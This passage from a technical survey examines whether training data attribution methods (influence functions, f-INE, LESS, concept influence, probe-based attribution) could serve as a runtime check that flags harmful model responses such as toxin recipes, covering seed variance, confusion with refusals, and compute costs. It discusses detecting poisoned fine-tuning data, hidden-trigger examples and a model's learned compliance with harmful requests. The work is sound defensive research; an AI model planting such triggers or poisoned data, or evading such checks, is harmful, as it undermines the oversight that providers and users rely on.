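Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect would vary between training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as drawing one model at random from a distribution of possible models. An example's influence is then the difference between the distributions of outputs with and without that example in the training data. These distributions can differ in their average, variance or whole shape.

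Removing a cluster of training data can greatly change how individual models behave without changing the average across models. Suppose that every model trained with the cluster gives a harmful answer with probability 0.5. Without the cluster, half of the models give it with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05, so the average is still 0.5. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but sharply increased the spread.

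They also argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Suppose removing a document raises the loss on a response by 0.002 on average, while the loss varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. Researchers would need about 5,000 training runs with the document and 5,000 without it to reduce the standard error to half the average difference. A low correlation between an influence method's estimates and the results from a handful of retrained models is therefore weak evidence against the method.

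Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. Imagine that someone tosses a coin to decide whether to leave a set of examples S out of the training data, trains the model, and reveals only its loss on the response. The more reliably an observer can tell whether S was there, the more influence S has. Panda and colleagues call this f-influence. They show that after many training steps a single number, μ, approximately describes how hard the test is:

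μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

Here α is how often the observer wrongly concludes that S was missing, β is how often the observer misses a real removal, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. At an α of 5 per cent, the observer overlooks 74 per cent of removals when μ is 1 and about 9 per cent when μ is 3. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. The f-INE algorithm estimates it from a single run. At each training step, it compares the gradient dot products of batches that include S with those of batches that don't.

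At ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Panda and colleagues presented results for a small network trained on handwritten digits. Swapping the order of two training images cut the influence function's score for one of them from 8.65 to 3.42, while the f-INE score fell from 2.76 to 2.44. They also measured how much the sets of examples selected by each method overlapped across random seeds. Their consistency score is the number of examples two sets share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over pairs of runs.

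| Method | Consistency | Shared examples in two sets of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.564 | 72 |
| Influence functions | 0.567 | 72 |
| TRAK | 0.736 | 85 |
| f-INE | 0.938 | 97 |

TracIn adds up gradient dot products from several points in training. The last column converts the scores into a more familiar form. A high consistency score doesn't show that a method is accurate, because a method that always selected the first hundred training examples would score a perfect 1. Panda and colleagues report, however, that f-INE was also better than competing methods at finding mislabelled digits and at finding poisoned instructions in the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

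How much a ranking varies between seeds also depends on what developers measure. In the experiment with planted wrong answers in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, TracIn's AUPRC for finding the planted examples was 0.481 when it used the loss on the whole response, with a standard deviation of 0.223 over three seeds. When it used only the model's raw score for the answer letter, the AUPRC was 0.872, with a standard deviation of 0.028. Harmful outputs such as a toxin recipe have no answer letter, so a runtime check would probably have to use the less stable whole-response loss.

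### A score of 0.62 against a threshold of 0.60

Suppose the dangerous clusters' share of the influence on a response is 0.62 on average across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the check flags anything above 0.60. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability that a given seed produces no flag is

Φ((0.60 − 0.62) / 0.05) = Φ(−0.4) ≈ 0.34

So about one training run in three would fail to flag the response. Two independently trained models would give different results 45 per cent of the time (2 × 0.345 × 0.655). If 0.62 is a single measurement and the true average is unknown, the uncertainty is larger, and a second run would reverse the flag about 39 per cent of the time.

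The problem affects only responses that score near the threshold. A response with an average score of 0.65 would go unflagged with 16 per cent of seeds, and one with an average of 0.70 with only about 2 per cent.

One objection is that a provider deploys only one model. If that model relies on the poisons forum and a model trained with another seed would not, their influence scores can differ and both be correct. The error that matters is the one in the deployed model's score, and variation between seeds is a poor measure of it.

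This is a good argument for methods that follow the actual training run, such as MAGIC. It is weaker for methods that need less compute, such as EK-FAC. These come closer to estimating an average over seeds, so variation between seeds adds error to their estimates for the deployed model. Suppose the average is 0.62 but the deployed model's true value is 0.57. A method that correctly estimated the average would flag the response, even though the deployed model's value is below the threshold.

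Developers could measure some of the remaining error without retraining, by repeating the calculation with different damping constants, random projections and samples for estimating the Hessian. Close agreement would show that these choices matter little, but the estimates could all still be wrong in the same direction.

### When researchers change the data

Some studies have tested whether the data that the scores single out affects the behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two chat models with about 7 billion parameters on 20 harmful examples mixed with varying numbers of harmless ones. The harmful examples were clearly responsible for the models' behaviour, since Llama 2 complied with 0.48 per cent of harmful test prompts after fine-tuning on harmless data alone and 90.48 per cent after fine-tuning on a mixture.

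Li and colleagues then checked whether the training example with the highest influence on a harmful response was itself harmful. For the three influence methods they tested on Llama 2, it was harmful 92.5 to 95 per cent of the time when half of the data was harmful, and 29.2 to 52.5 per cent of the time when a quarter was. When 8 per cent of the data was harmful, the figure was only 0.1 to 7.3 per cent, below the 8 per cent expected from picking an example at random. For a response about insider trading, one method's top example was about recycling paper, and the other two ranked an explanation of linear regression highest.

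Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. They also blame the definition of influence itself, because a large change in the parameters need not change what the model does. They tested the highest-ranked training examples, not the total score for a cluster, so a check that adds up scores might do better. But dangerous documents would usually make up far less than 8 per cent of a real training set.

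In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and 64,000 fine-tuning examples. The main behaviour they studied was declining to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to pick the 1,600 examples that should most encourage this behaviour and the 1,600 that should most discourage it. They then retrained the models after deleting each group, doubling its weight, or keeping its questions and rewriting the answers, with the data in the same order every time.

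Deleting or doubling the chosen examples had weak and inconsistent effects, often no better than with random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Choosing 800 or 3,200 examples instead produced no clear pattern either. Rewriting examples worked much better. After ordinary fine-tuning, the largest model declined to answer 46.9 per cent of the unanswerable questions. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the examples that should most discourage declining to show declining instead, the figure rose to 63.3 per cent. Rewriting random examples in the same way raised it to only 50.2 per cent.

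They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the largest model's score on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, where a higher score means a safer model. Without any change, the model scored 0.841.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Should encourage refusal | Should discourage refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
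| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the examples that should encourage refusal made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of the others made it slightly safer. Differences this small may be noise, but influence functions are supposed to predict this kind of change. Rewriting the responses in the same examples to comply reduced safety far more than rewriting random ones, although the difference almost disappeared on another set of harmful prompts (0.334 against 0.346).

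The ranking therefore helped identify examples relevant to refusal, but did not reliably predict the effect of removing them. That could be enough for an alarm that only needs to detect a connection with dangerous data, but it would not show that the flagged data caused the response.

Deleting the top-ranked training examples can fail to remove a behaviour even when the scores are right. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For every behaviour except refusal, deleting the top-ranked 10 per cent was generally no better than deleting a random 10 per cent, whichever method they used to rank the examples. But most of the behaviours also appeared when they trained the model only on coding problems.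 Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned many of them before fine-tuning, in which case no method could have found a small set of fine-tuning examples whose deletion would remove them.

Their control experiment is stronger evidence against influence functions, because the responsible data was known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave on other topics too, with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on this mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7 per cent of the time. Deleting a random half of the data reduced this to 13.9 per cent, and deleting the half that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced it to 12.2 per cent. The half that EK-FAC ranked highest contained 71 per cent of the bad examples, but the remaining 1,751 were enough to sustain most of the behaviour.

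Removal has worked in other narrow cases. In the experiment with planted wrong answers, deleting the tenth of the data that TracIn ranked highest by its score for the answer letter nearly eliminated the behaviour. *Concept Influence* also reports success in making a model more or less "evil" by filtering four fine-tuning sets, including bad medical advice and insecure code. In these cases, the behaviour came from a small, distinctive body of data. The same may be true of information about a rare toxin, but probably not of a general willingness to help.

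### Averaging over clusters and checkpoints

Scoring whole clusters should reduce random error. If the estimates for 400 documents have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 each, the standard deviation of their average is 0.0025. Clusters also make retraining tests easier. If removing one document raises the loss by 0.002 and the effects add up, removing 100 raises it by 0.2. That increase would stand out from the variation between seeds after one or two runs instead of thousands. Basu and colleagues suggested testing groups for this reason.

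But averaging cannot remove an error that all the documents share, such as one caused by a poor damping constant. The linear approximation is also less accurate for larger groups. Bae and colleagues found that its error rose sharply as they removed more data, even when measured against the PBRF. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) therefore judges group estimates against the full, nonlinear PBRF. Clustering thus reduces some random error but adds systematic error, and the best cluster size would have to be found by experiment.

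Developers could also average scores over checkpoints, the copies of the model saved during training. Luo and colleagues warn that raw scores from different checkpoints are not comparable, because the gradients and the Hessian both change. Converting each checkpoint's scores into shares before averaging removes only the differences in overall scale.

Checkpoints do not provide independent measurements either, so averaging over them reduces error less than it otherwise would. If four independent estimates each had a standard deviation of 0.05, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.025, and the chance of missing the response with the score of 0.62 would fall from 34 to 21 per cent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would fall only to 31 per cent, and even an unlimited number of checkpoints would leave it at 29 per cent. An average over checkpoints also reflects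 the whole course of training, including early stages whose effects later training may have erased.

A provider could instead send borderline responses to a reviewer. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a band of 1.64 standard deviations on either side of the threshold runs from about 0.52 to 0.68. If the errors are normal and unbiased, any given response would have at most a 5 per cent chance of being scored on the wrong side of the threshold without being reviewed. Whether reviewers could keep up would depend on how many harmless responses fall inside the band.

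## Whether influence separates harmful responses from harmless ones

Suppose two chat models are asked how to extract a toxin from a plant. One gives the recipe. The other refuses, names the toxin, warns that a tiny dose can kill and suggests calling a poisons helpline. Both answers require knowledge of the plant, the toxin and the danger, so both may be influenced by the same forum posts and textbook chapter. An attribution check that responds mainly to the subject of an answer would therefore flag both or neither.

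In principle, influence scores can distinguish the refusal from the recipe, because developers also train chat models on examples of refusals, which should make the refusal more likely and the recipe less likely. The table compares the scores that an accurate method might give with those of a crude method that mostly detects the subject.

| Training cluster | Recipe (accurate) | Refusal (accurate) | Recipe (crude) | Refusal (crude) |
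|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons forum | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Toxicology textbook | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gardening guides | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusals of similar requests | −4 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Forum's share of positive influence | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

A threshold of 0.4 on the accurate scores flags the recipe and allows the refusal. The crude scores for the two responses differ by only 0.05, which is no larger than the variation between random seeds assumed in the previous section.

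### Tracing a known harm and judging an unknown response

The crude method still ranks the poisons forum first for the recipe, which would satisfy a researcher who already knew the recipe was harmful and only wanted to find its source. This kind of tracing compares the influence of different training examples on one response. A runtime check has to compare the influence of the same dangerous clusters on different responses, without knowing which responses are harmful. A method that traces sources perfectly can therefore still be useless as a runtime check.

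Almost all the experiments so far test tracing. Since they include no harmless responses, they cannot give a false alarm rate.

A direct test of the check would compare harmful and harmless responses on the same subjects, such as recipes for poisons, refusals to give those recipes, and nurses' leaflets about the same poisons. Researchers would compute the dangerous share for each response and see whether it was higher for the harmful ones. None of the studies below does this, but several show how easily attribution methods confuse harmful text with harmless text that resembles it.

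### Unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones

*DATE-LM* makes the broadest comparison. Its toxicity test mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples, each a prompt with a harmful answer, into 10,000 harmless conversations. The researchers ran the test separately with 97 examples from ToxicChat (a collection of real users' conversations), 66 from XSTest-Response and 70 from JailbreakBench.

They fine-tuned a model on each mixture and scored every training example against 10 to 30 queries, which were other unsafe examples from the same collection. They averaged each training example's scores over the queries and used AUPRC to measure how well the averages ranked the hidden examples above the rest. A random ranking would have an AUPRC of 0.007 to 0.010.

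In a second version of the test, the harmless data also included 66 to 121 safe answers, such as refusals, to prompts similar to the unsafe ones. One example is a request for advice on treating women as the Taliban did, followed by a refusal and the reasons for it. Developers add examples like this to real training sets to make models safer. The table gives the AUPRC averaged over the three collections.

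| Method | Without safe refusals | With safe refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| GradSafe | 0.546 | 0.546 |
| LESS, Pythia-1b | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| EK-FAC, Pythia-1b | 0.571 | 0.313 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Embedding similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |

LESS compares the directions of two gradients after adjusting for how the training algorithm scales its updates. Embedding similarity compares the model's internal representations of two texts at their last token. *DATE-LM* doesn't count it as attribution, because the method doesn't estimate how training on an example changes the model.

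The refusals lowered WildGuard's score by only 0.010, but they lowered the score of LESS by 0.189 on Pythia-1b and that of embedding similarity by 0.404 on Llama-3.1-8B. The attribution methods ranked many safe refusals among their top 100 training examples, and the researchers concluded that these methods are highly sensitive to similarities in style, even where the intent differs.

GradSafe's unchanged AUPRC is hard to interpret. GradSafe compares gradients for the prompt followed by "Sure", so a dangerous prompt should score the same whether the stored answer complies or refuses. Adding refusals should therefore have lowered the AUPRC, but the figures are identical to three decimal places in all three collections, so they may not be a real test of how GradSafe handles refusals.

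The results behind the averages also differ widely between collections. On JailbreakBench, whose examples follow a regular format, LESS's AUPRC fell from 1.000 to 0.484 with Pythia-1b and from 0.767 to 0.114 with Llama-3.1-8B. On XSTest-Response, it rose from 0.724 to 0.734 with Pythia-1b and from 0.615 to 0.744 with Llama-3.1-8B. Adding harmless examples to a fixed ranking can't raise its AUPRC, so the underlying scores must have changed, presumably because the models had trained on the refusals too. Refusals seem to lower performance most where a shared format had made the task easy.

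A simple filter could remove refusals, such as the poisons helpline answer, before attribution begins, because they are easy to recognise from their text. It would not remove the nurses' leaflet, which answers its question in full and shares much of its vocabulary with the recipe.

Like the other tracing experiments, this one ranks training data, so even its higher scores don't measure how many harmless responses a runtime check would flag.

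### When the model's own response is the query

The queries in the main test were unsafe answers from the same collections as the hidden examples, so the two often shared a style and format. An appendix to *DATE-LM* reports results with the model's own unsafe responses as queries instead, using only those that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, had given the worst possible safety score. Each cell in the table shows the AUPRC with the collection's answers as queries, followed by the AUPRC with the model's own responses.

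| Method | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.084 → 0.210 | 0.483 → 0.006 | 0.999 → 0.004 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.106 → 0.097 | 0.647 → 0.006 | 1.000 → 0.003 |
| LESS | 0.388 → 0.097 | 0.724 → 0.006 | 1.000 → 0.002 |
| DataInf | 0.204 → 0.100 | 0.487 → 0.006 | 0.999 → 0.004 |
| EK-FAC | 0.216 → 0.100 | 0.497 → 0.006 | 1.000 → 0.007 |

Every score fell to 0.10 or below, except that of the plain dot product on ToxicChat. On XSTest-Response and JailbreakBench, the methods did no better than chance.

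This is the benchmark's most important result for a runtime check, because such a check has only the model's own response to work with. The main test was also easier because it averaged over 10 to 30 queries, while a runtime check has to judge each response separately. The appendix test used only the version without refusals, so there were none to confuse the methods.

The researchers attribute the drop to noise in the gradients of the model's responses. But the hidden unsafe examples may also have had little effect on those responses. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1b on harmless conversations alone, it gave the worst kind of answer to 62 per cent of the XSTest-Response prompts, compared with 74 per cent when the training data also included the unsafe examples. For JailbreakBench, the figures were 33.3 and 38.7 per cent. Most of these responses would probably have occurred without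 the unsafe examples, so a method that didn't attribute them to those examples may have been right.

The ToxicChat results fit this explanation. The unsafe examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 4.7 to 9.3 per cent, and the methods still scored at least ten times better than chance. The results of deleting examples are also consistent with it. On JailbreakBench, LESS had ranked the hidden examples perfectly with the collection's answers as queries, but after the 30 examples it ranked highest were deleted and Pythia-1b was retrained, the rate of harmful answers was 42.0 per cent, no lower than before.

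Under either explanation, the check fails to flag the harmful response. Either the gradients are too noisy to reveal a link to dangerous data, which is a flaw in the attribution method, or the response comes from something else and there is no strong link to find. Both explanations are based on a single model with one billion parameters, though, and responses from larger models may be easier to trace.

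### Ordinary words in a harmful answer

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, had already run into the noise problem. The gradient of a response's loss is the sum of the gradients for its tokens:

∇L(r) = ∇L(r₁) + ∇L(r₂) + … + ∇L(rₘ)

Most tokens in a long harmful answer belong to greetings, connecting phrases and harmless facts. The few dangerous tokens have stronger gradients, but the other tokens' gradients can together outweigh them.

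Suppose a recipe has 10 dangerous tokens, each with the gradient (0, 5), and 190 ordinary tokens, each with the gradient (1, 0). The gradients sum to (190, 50), which has a cosine of only 0.25 with (0, 1), the gradient of a purely dangerous training example. If the recipe had just 10 ordinary tokens, the sum would be (10, 50) and the cosine 0.98. Padding the recipe with ordinary tokens therefore lowers the cosine without making the recipe less dangerous.

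Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by using confirmed unsafe training examples as queries instead of the model's long answers. To find these examples, they ran Llama Guard over a training set of more than 40,000 and had people check the fewer than 200 that it flagged. Their method beat the best existing detectors by up to 7.5 per cent in AUPRC at finding data that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. A runtime check can't copy this step, because it would no longer be examining the response. It would also depend on a classifier from the start.

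The test on gender bias is more encouraging. The model's outputs were short, and tracing them directly worked well, beating other detectors by up to 44.1 per cent, so developers could try scoring a long response sentence by sentence. But this creates more chances for a false alarm. If each sentence in a harmless answer has a 1 per cent chance of triggering one, and the errors are independent, a 20-sentence answer has an 18 per cent chance of triggering at least one.

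A newer version of the work, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, was published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It distinguishes "critical" tokens, which make a text unsafe, from "neutral" ones, which only make it fluent, and reduces the noise from neutral tokens in both the training examples and the queries. The paper reports significant improvements over other attribution methods and better results than leading detectors, most of which are classifiers.

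In the example above, removing all the neutral tokens would raise the cosine from 0.25 to 1. But the method still starts from a small set of texts known to be unsafe. When we don't know whether a response is harmful, deciding which tokens are critical is much of the problem. For example, "heat", "filter" and "dissolve" are critical in a toxin recipe but neutral in instructions for making vanilla extract.

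### The opening of the response

*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, which appeared in October 2025 and later at the conference ICLR 2026, avoids most of the response's tokens altogether. Its method, representation gradient tracing, gives each prompt and response a signature made of two parts:

- the model's internal representation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the request
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response, which shows how the model's internal state would have to change to make that response more likely

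The influence score is the cosine between the signatures of a training example and a test case. It measures similarity and does not estimate the leave-one-out effect.

The researchers mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The new method had an AUPRC between 0.997 and 1.000 for finding the harmful examples, compared with 0.591 to 0.728 for LESS. It also found examples with a hidden trigger almost perfectly, while LESS reached at most 0.113. The clean and altered examples in that test were otherwise very similar, so the method can detect more than a broad difference in subject.

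The test on harmful examples, however, had no safe refusals as distractors. Only the harmful examples were built around harmful requests, so the half of the signature that describes the prompt could account for much of the success, although using both halves improved the results. A runtime check would have to separate a harmful answer from a refusal of the same request. The prompt half is identical in that case, so only the gradient at the start of the response can distinguish them.

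That may be enough when one answer starts with "Sure" and the other with "I can't". It is less promising when a harmful answer opens with a warning, or a harmless one opens with the same cheerful phrase as the recipe. The signature from the model's last layer, which usually gave strong results, reflects little beyond the prompt and the opening of the response, so a dangerous step in the fifth paragraph would hardly affect it.

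The same paper identifies a bias that could cause ordinary gradient methods to flag refusals as dangerous. Short texts, which refusals often are, tend to have longer gradients because the loss is averaged over tokens. With plain dot products, a two-line refusal could have a higher total influence from the poisons forum than a two-page recipe, only because its gradient is longer. Cosines and the dangerous-share rule avoid this bias.

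### Tracing a concept instead of a text

A third way to reduce the noise is to stop asking what made these exact words likely. *Concept Influence* represents a trait, such as "evil" or flattery of the user, as a direction v in the model's internal activity. The activation of the concept on a response r is f(r) = v · a(r), where a(r) is the model's internal state at a chosen layer. The score replaces the gradient of the loss with the gradient of this activation:

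score of z = −∇f(r)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

With the minus sign, a positive score means that training on z strengthens the concept when the model processes r.

When asked about revenge, a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions recommended violence and mentioned identity checks and free-speech law in passing. Ordinary influence functions traced the response to text about legal terms, tax relief and cookery. When the concept of "evil" was the target instead, the top clusters concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all their influence came from the misaligned half of the training data.

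Retraining supported the method. In the four fine-tuning sets from the previous section, removing the examples with the highest concept scores reduced misaligned behaviour more than removing those that ordinary influence functions ranked highest. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent sometimes produced a more "evil" model than training on the whole set. But half the examples in each set were misaligned, so there were far more to find than in *DATE-LM*.

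Concept scores had a smaller advantage over ordinary influence functions on OpenAssistant, a set of real conversations of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. The researchers used both kinds of score to select the safest training data. Concept scores did better when the researchers kept more than a tenth of the data. They did slightly worse when the researchers kept very little, but that difference was within the margin of error.

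The best method on OpenAssistant measured how strongly each training example activated the concept, without using gradients. A model trained on the safest 5 per cent of the data by this measure followed instructions as well as one trained on all of it, scoring 67 on a standard test, and its "evil" score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. But the method sometimes failed to find the harmful examples in a set of wrong answers to maths problems, which can teach a model to misbehave on unrelated topics.

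If the concept direction picks out harmful text, a provider could skip the training data and apply it directly to the response, as a classifier on the model's internal activity. Attribution would then explain where the behaviour came from, but it wouldn't be needed to detect the harm. "Evil" is also a poor description of a toxin recipe, which can be worded as calmly and politely as the nurses' leaflet.

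### What decides between refusing and complying

To produce a recipe for a toxin, a model must have learned about the toxin and must comply with the request. A refusal may draw on the same knowledge, so the difference between the two answers probably depends more on the data that taught the model when to comply. A check that treats only clusters of recipes and poison forums as dangerous could miss that data completely.

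*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* studies refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model that refused only 62.7 per cent of harmful prompts. The researchers selected 75 features of the model's internal activity and used them to fit a linear formula that predicts how likely the model is to begin its answer with "I can't". They then simulated one training step on each of 200 examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones, and measured how the formula's weights shifted.

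The formula only weakly predicted whether the model would refuse or comply. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it was right 69.6 per cent of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 68.0 per cent of the time. It beat guessing by more on a balanced set of harmful prompts, where it was right 63.9 per cent of the time and guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Some features were ambiguous, including one that responded both to requests for conspiracy stories and to the routine task of extracting subject lines from company emails.

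When the researchers divided the scores by the length of the gradient, the refusals and the helpful answers came out in the opposite order from what they expected, so they left the scores undivided. In *DATE-LM*, however, methods that cancel gradient length generally did better. A check tuned on one task could therefore have the wrong setting for another.

The scores were still useful for repairing the training data. Some examples mainly affected features they were not meant to change, and retraining without them improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on all the examples. Here too, the researchers used attribution after the fact, on a few hundred examples whose purpose they already knew.

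Data that makes a model more compliant may also look innocent. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) shows that ordinary fine-tuning sets often contain examples that weaken a model's safety without looking harmful. Developers who label clusters by reading them would leave such examples out of the dangerous group.

### Tracing a harmful habit in OLMo 2

The most convincing case of tracing a known harm to training data concerns this kind of willingness to comply. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri described it in February 2026 in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The behaviour emerged during the ordinary training of OLMo 2 7B, an open language model, whereas in most of the experiments above the researchers planted it.

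The behaviour appeared in the later of the two training stages that the study compares. The model first learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as accepted and the other as rejected (direct preference optimisation). After the second stage, it often complied with harmful requests that included an instruction about format. It refused every time when asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95 per cent of the time when asked for the same message in "no more than 50 words". After the first stage, it had refused both requests.

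To find the cause, Xiao and Aranguri compared differences between answers:

1. They generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 on which only the later model, and only with the added instruction, gave a harmful answer.
2. For each request, they took the average internal activity for the later model's answer and subtracted the average for the earlier model's refusal. The average of the 150 differences is the probe.
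3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the average activity for the rejected answer from the average for the accepted one.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine between their difference and the probe.

They computed all the activity with the earlier model. Subtraction removes much of what the two answers have in common, as in the contrastive score of Sindlinger and colleagues. For example, a harmful answer might be (4, 1) and a refusal (4, −1), where the first number represents the subject and the second represents compliance. Their cosine similarity is 0.88, but the difference between them is (0, 2), which contains only compliance. Real answers also differ in wording and length, and averaging over 150 requests helps remove those differences.

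In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer typically complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused, so the labels looked wrong. In the bottom-ranked pairs, the accepted answers were the refusals.

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data and repeated the later training stage. They tested each new model on 120 harmful requests with format instructions from a collection of real conversations. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, reduced the rate of harmful answers by 63 per cent. Keeping those pairs but swapping their labels reduced it by 78 per cent, but also slightly lowered maths performance. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

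They ran the same experiment with LESS and with a language model that rated how toxic each answer was. At 30,000 pairs, the probe gave the largest reduction. At 3,000 pairs, the smallest size they tested, both alternatives did better. In this comparison, then, the probe is the better choice only if developers are willing to change a large part of the data.

The most effective change was to drop every preference pair containing an answer from the four worst-ranked of the twenty language models that had written the answers. This reduced harmful answers by 84 per cent, but it would remove more than a third of the pairs if all twenty models had contributed equally. The ranking methods also produced different sets of four, and the best set came from a variant of the probe that matched each pair with its closest single case instead of the average.

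Removing the pairs weakened the behaviour and reversing them weakened it further, which establishes a causal link that similarity alone could not. The results also show that a dangerous cluster may consist of preference labels instead of dangerous facts. But the probe began with 150 examples of a failure the researchers had already discovered, and they tested it on requests of the same form. They did not test whether it could pick out a harmful response in ordinary traffic.

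### Clusters found without labels

Goodfire also tried a version that doesn't start from a known failure. Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from the collection of real conversations and random pairs from the preference data. For each prompt, they computed the difference between the later and earlier models' answers, compared it with every pair's difference, then grouped the prompts and pairs with similar patterns.

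Two of the clusters contained harmful requests that the earlier model refused and the later one answered. The preference pairs rewarded compliance in one of these clusters and refusal, the opposite of what the model had learned, in the other. Other clusters reflected harmless changes, such as new formatting and wordier greetings. The harmful clusters mixed requests with and without format instructions, and Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that the technique would have rediscovered the original behaviour by itself.

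This method comes closer to a runtime check than anything else in these studies, since it doesn't require knowing in advance whether a response is harmful. A provider could label the clusters once and then assign each new response to one of them, but it would also have to run the earlier model on every prompt. People or a classifier would still have to supply the labels, because the method groups changes in behaviour without distinguishing harmful answers from harmless changes such as wordier greetings. It also detects only what changed between the two versions, so if the earlier model would have written the same toxin recipe, the difference is close to zero and there is nothing to trace.

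## What the check would cost for each response

The check is useful only if providers can afford to run it, even if it separates toxin recipes from refusals perfectly. Part of the cost comes before deployment, when developers compute a gradient for every training document, then shorten and store the gradients. The rest comes with each response, when the provider computes one more gradient and compares it with the stored ones.

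### The gradient of the response

A model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations to produce a token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A response of T tokens takes about 2PT operations, ignoring the prompt. To compute the response's gradient, the provider runs the finished text through the model again, which takes another 2PT operations, and then runs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter affected the loss and takes about 4PT. The gradient takes about 6PT operations in total, three times as many as generating the response.

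For 500 tokens from a model with 8 billion parameters, the response takes 8 trillion operations and the gradient takes 24 trillion. The user's wait would grow by a much smaller proportion, because the model writes one token at a time and reads all its parameters from memory for each. If the parameters fill 16 gigabytes and the memory supplies 3.2 terabytes per second, the response takes at least 2.5 seconds. The gradient calculation handles all 500 tokens together, so a processor that performs 400 trillion operations per second could finish it in 0.06 seconds. But providers use each read of the parameters to generate tokens for many users at once, so the extra arithmetic would still take up a large part of their capacity.

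The full gradient is as large as the model, 16 gigabytes here. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoGra, a method that never builds the full gradient. A layer's gradient is a sum of products of the layer's inputs and its error signals, so LoGra shortens both with small random matrices and multiplies the shortened versions. For a model of this size, these matrices take up about 1 gigabyte, whereas an ordinary random projection would need 128 terabytes.

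Developers can also stop the backward pass early. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used only a model's last four blocks of layers, which cut the time to compute gradients by about 90% in their test. In a model with 32 equal blocks, computing the gradient this way would take about 2.5PT operations instead of 6PT. But Choe and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a subset of layers does not capture all of an example's influence.

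### A gradient for every training document

Preparing the store requires computing a gradient for every document, as training does, so it takes about as much computation as one more pass through the training data. Choe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this often costs more than $1 million for a large language model. In a speed test in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), LoGra processed about 42 training examples per second when building the store, but 640 per second when scoring them. Developers also have to rebuild the store whenever they change the model's weights.

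Developers could instead save the gradients as training produces them. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, estimates that this adds 17 per cent to training time. But the early gradients come from a partly trained model rather than the finished one that writes the responses.

If developers store 4,096 two-byte numbers for each of a billion documents, they need 8.2 terabytes. At one bit per number, they need about 0.5 terabytes. If they store only 100,000 cluster averages, at two bytes per number, they need less than 1 gigabyte.

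These figures are optimistic, because accurate methods keep far more than 4,096 numbers per document. Chang and colleagues needed 87 terabytes for 365 million passages. Longer gradients would have improved the results for their 8-billion-parameter model, but they ran out of memory. LoGra keeps 4,096 numbers for each of the model's weight matrices, which came to 3.5 terabytes for a billion tokens. At that rate, the 4.6 trillion tokens that OLMoTrace searches would need about 16,000 terabytes. Choe and colleagues estimate that storage costs roughly $0.03 per terabyte per hour, which would come to about $4.2 million a year. A large company could afford that, but it would also have to read the stored data quickly enough to check each response.

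### Why reading the store takes longer than the arithmetic

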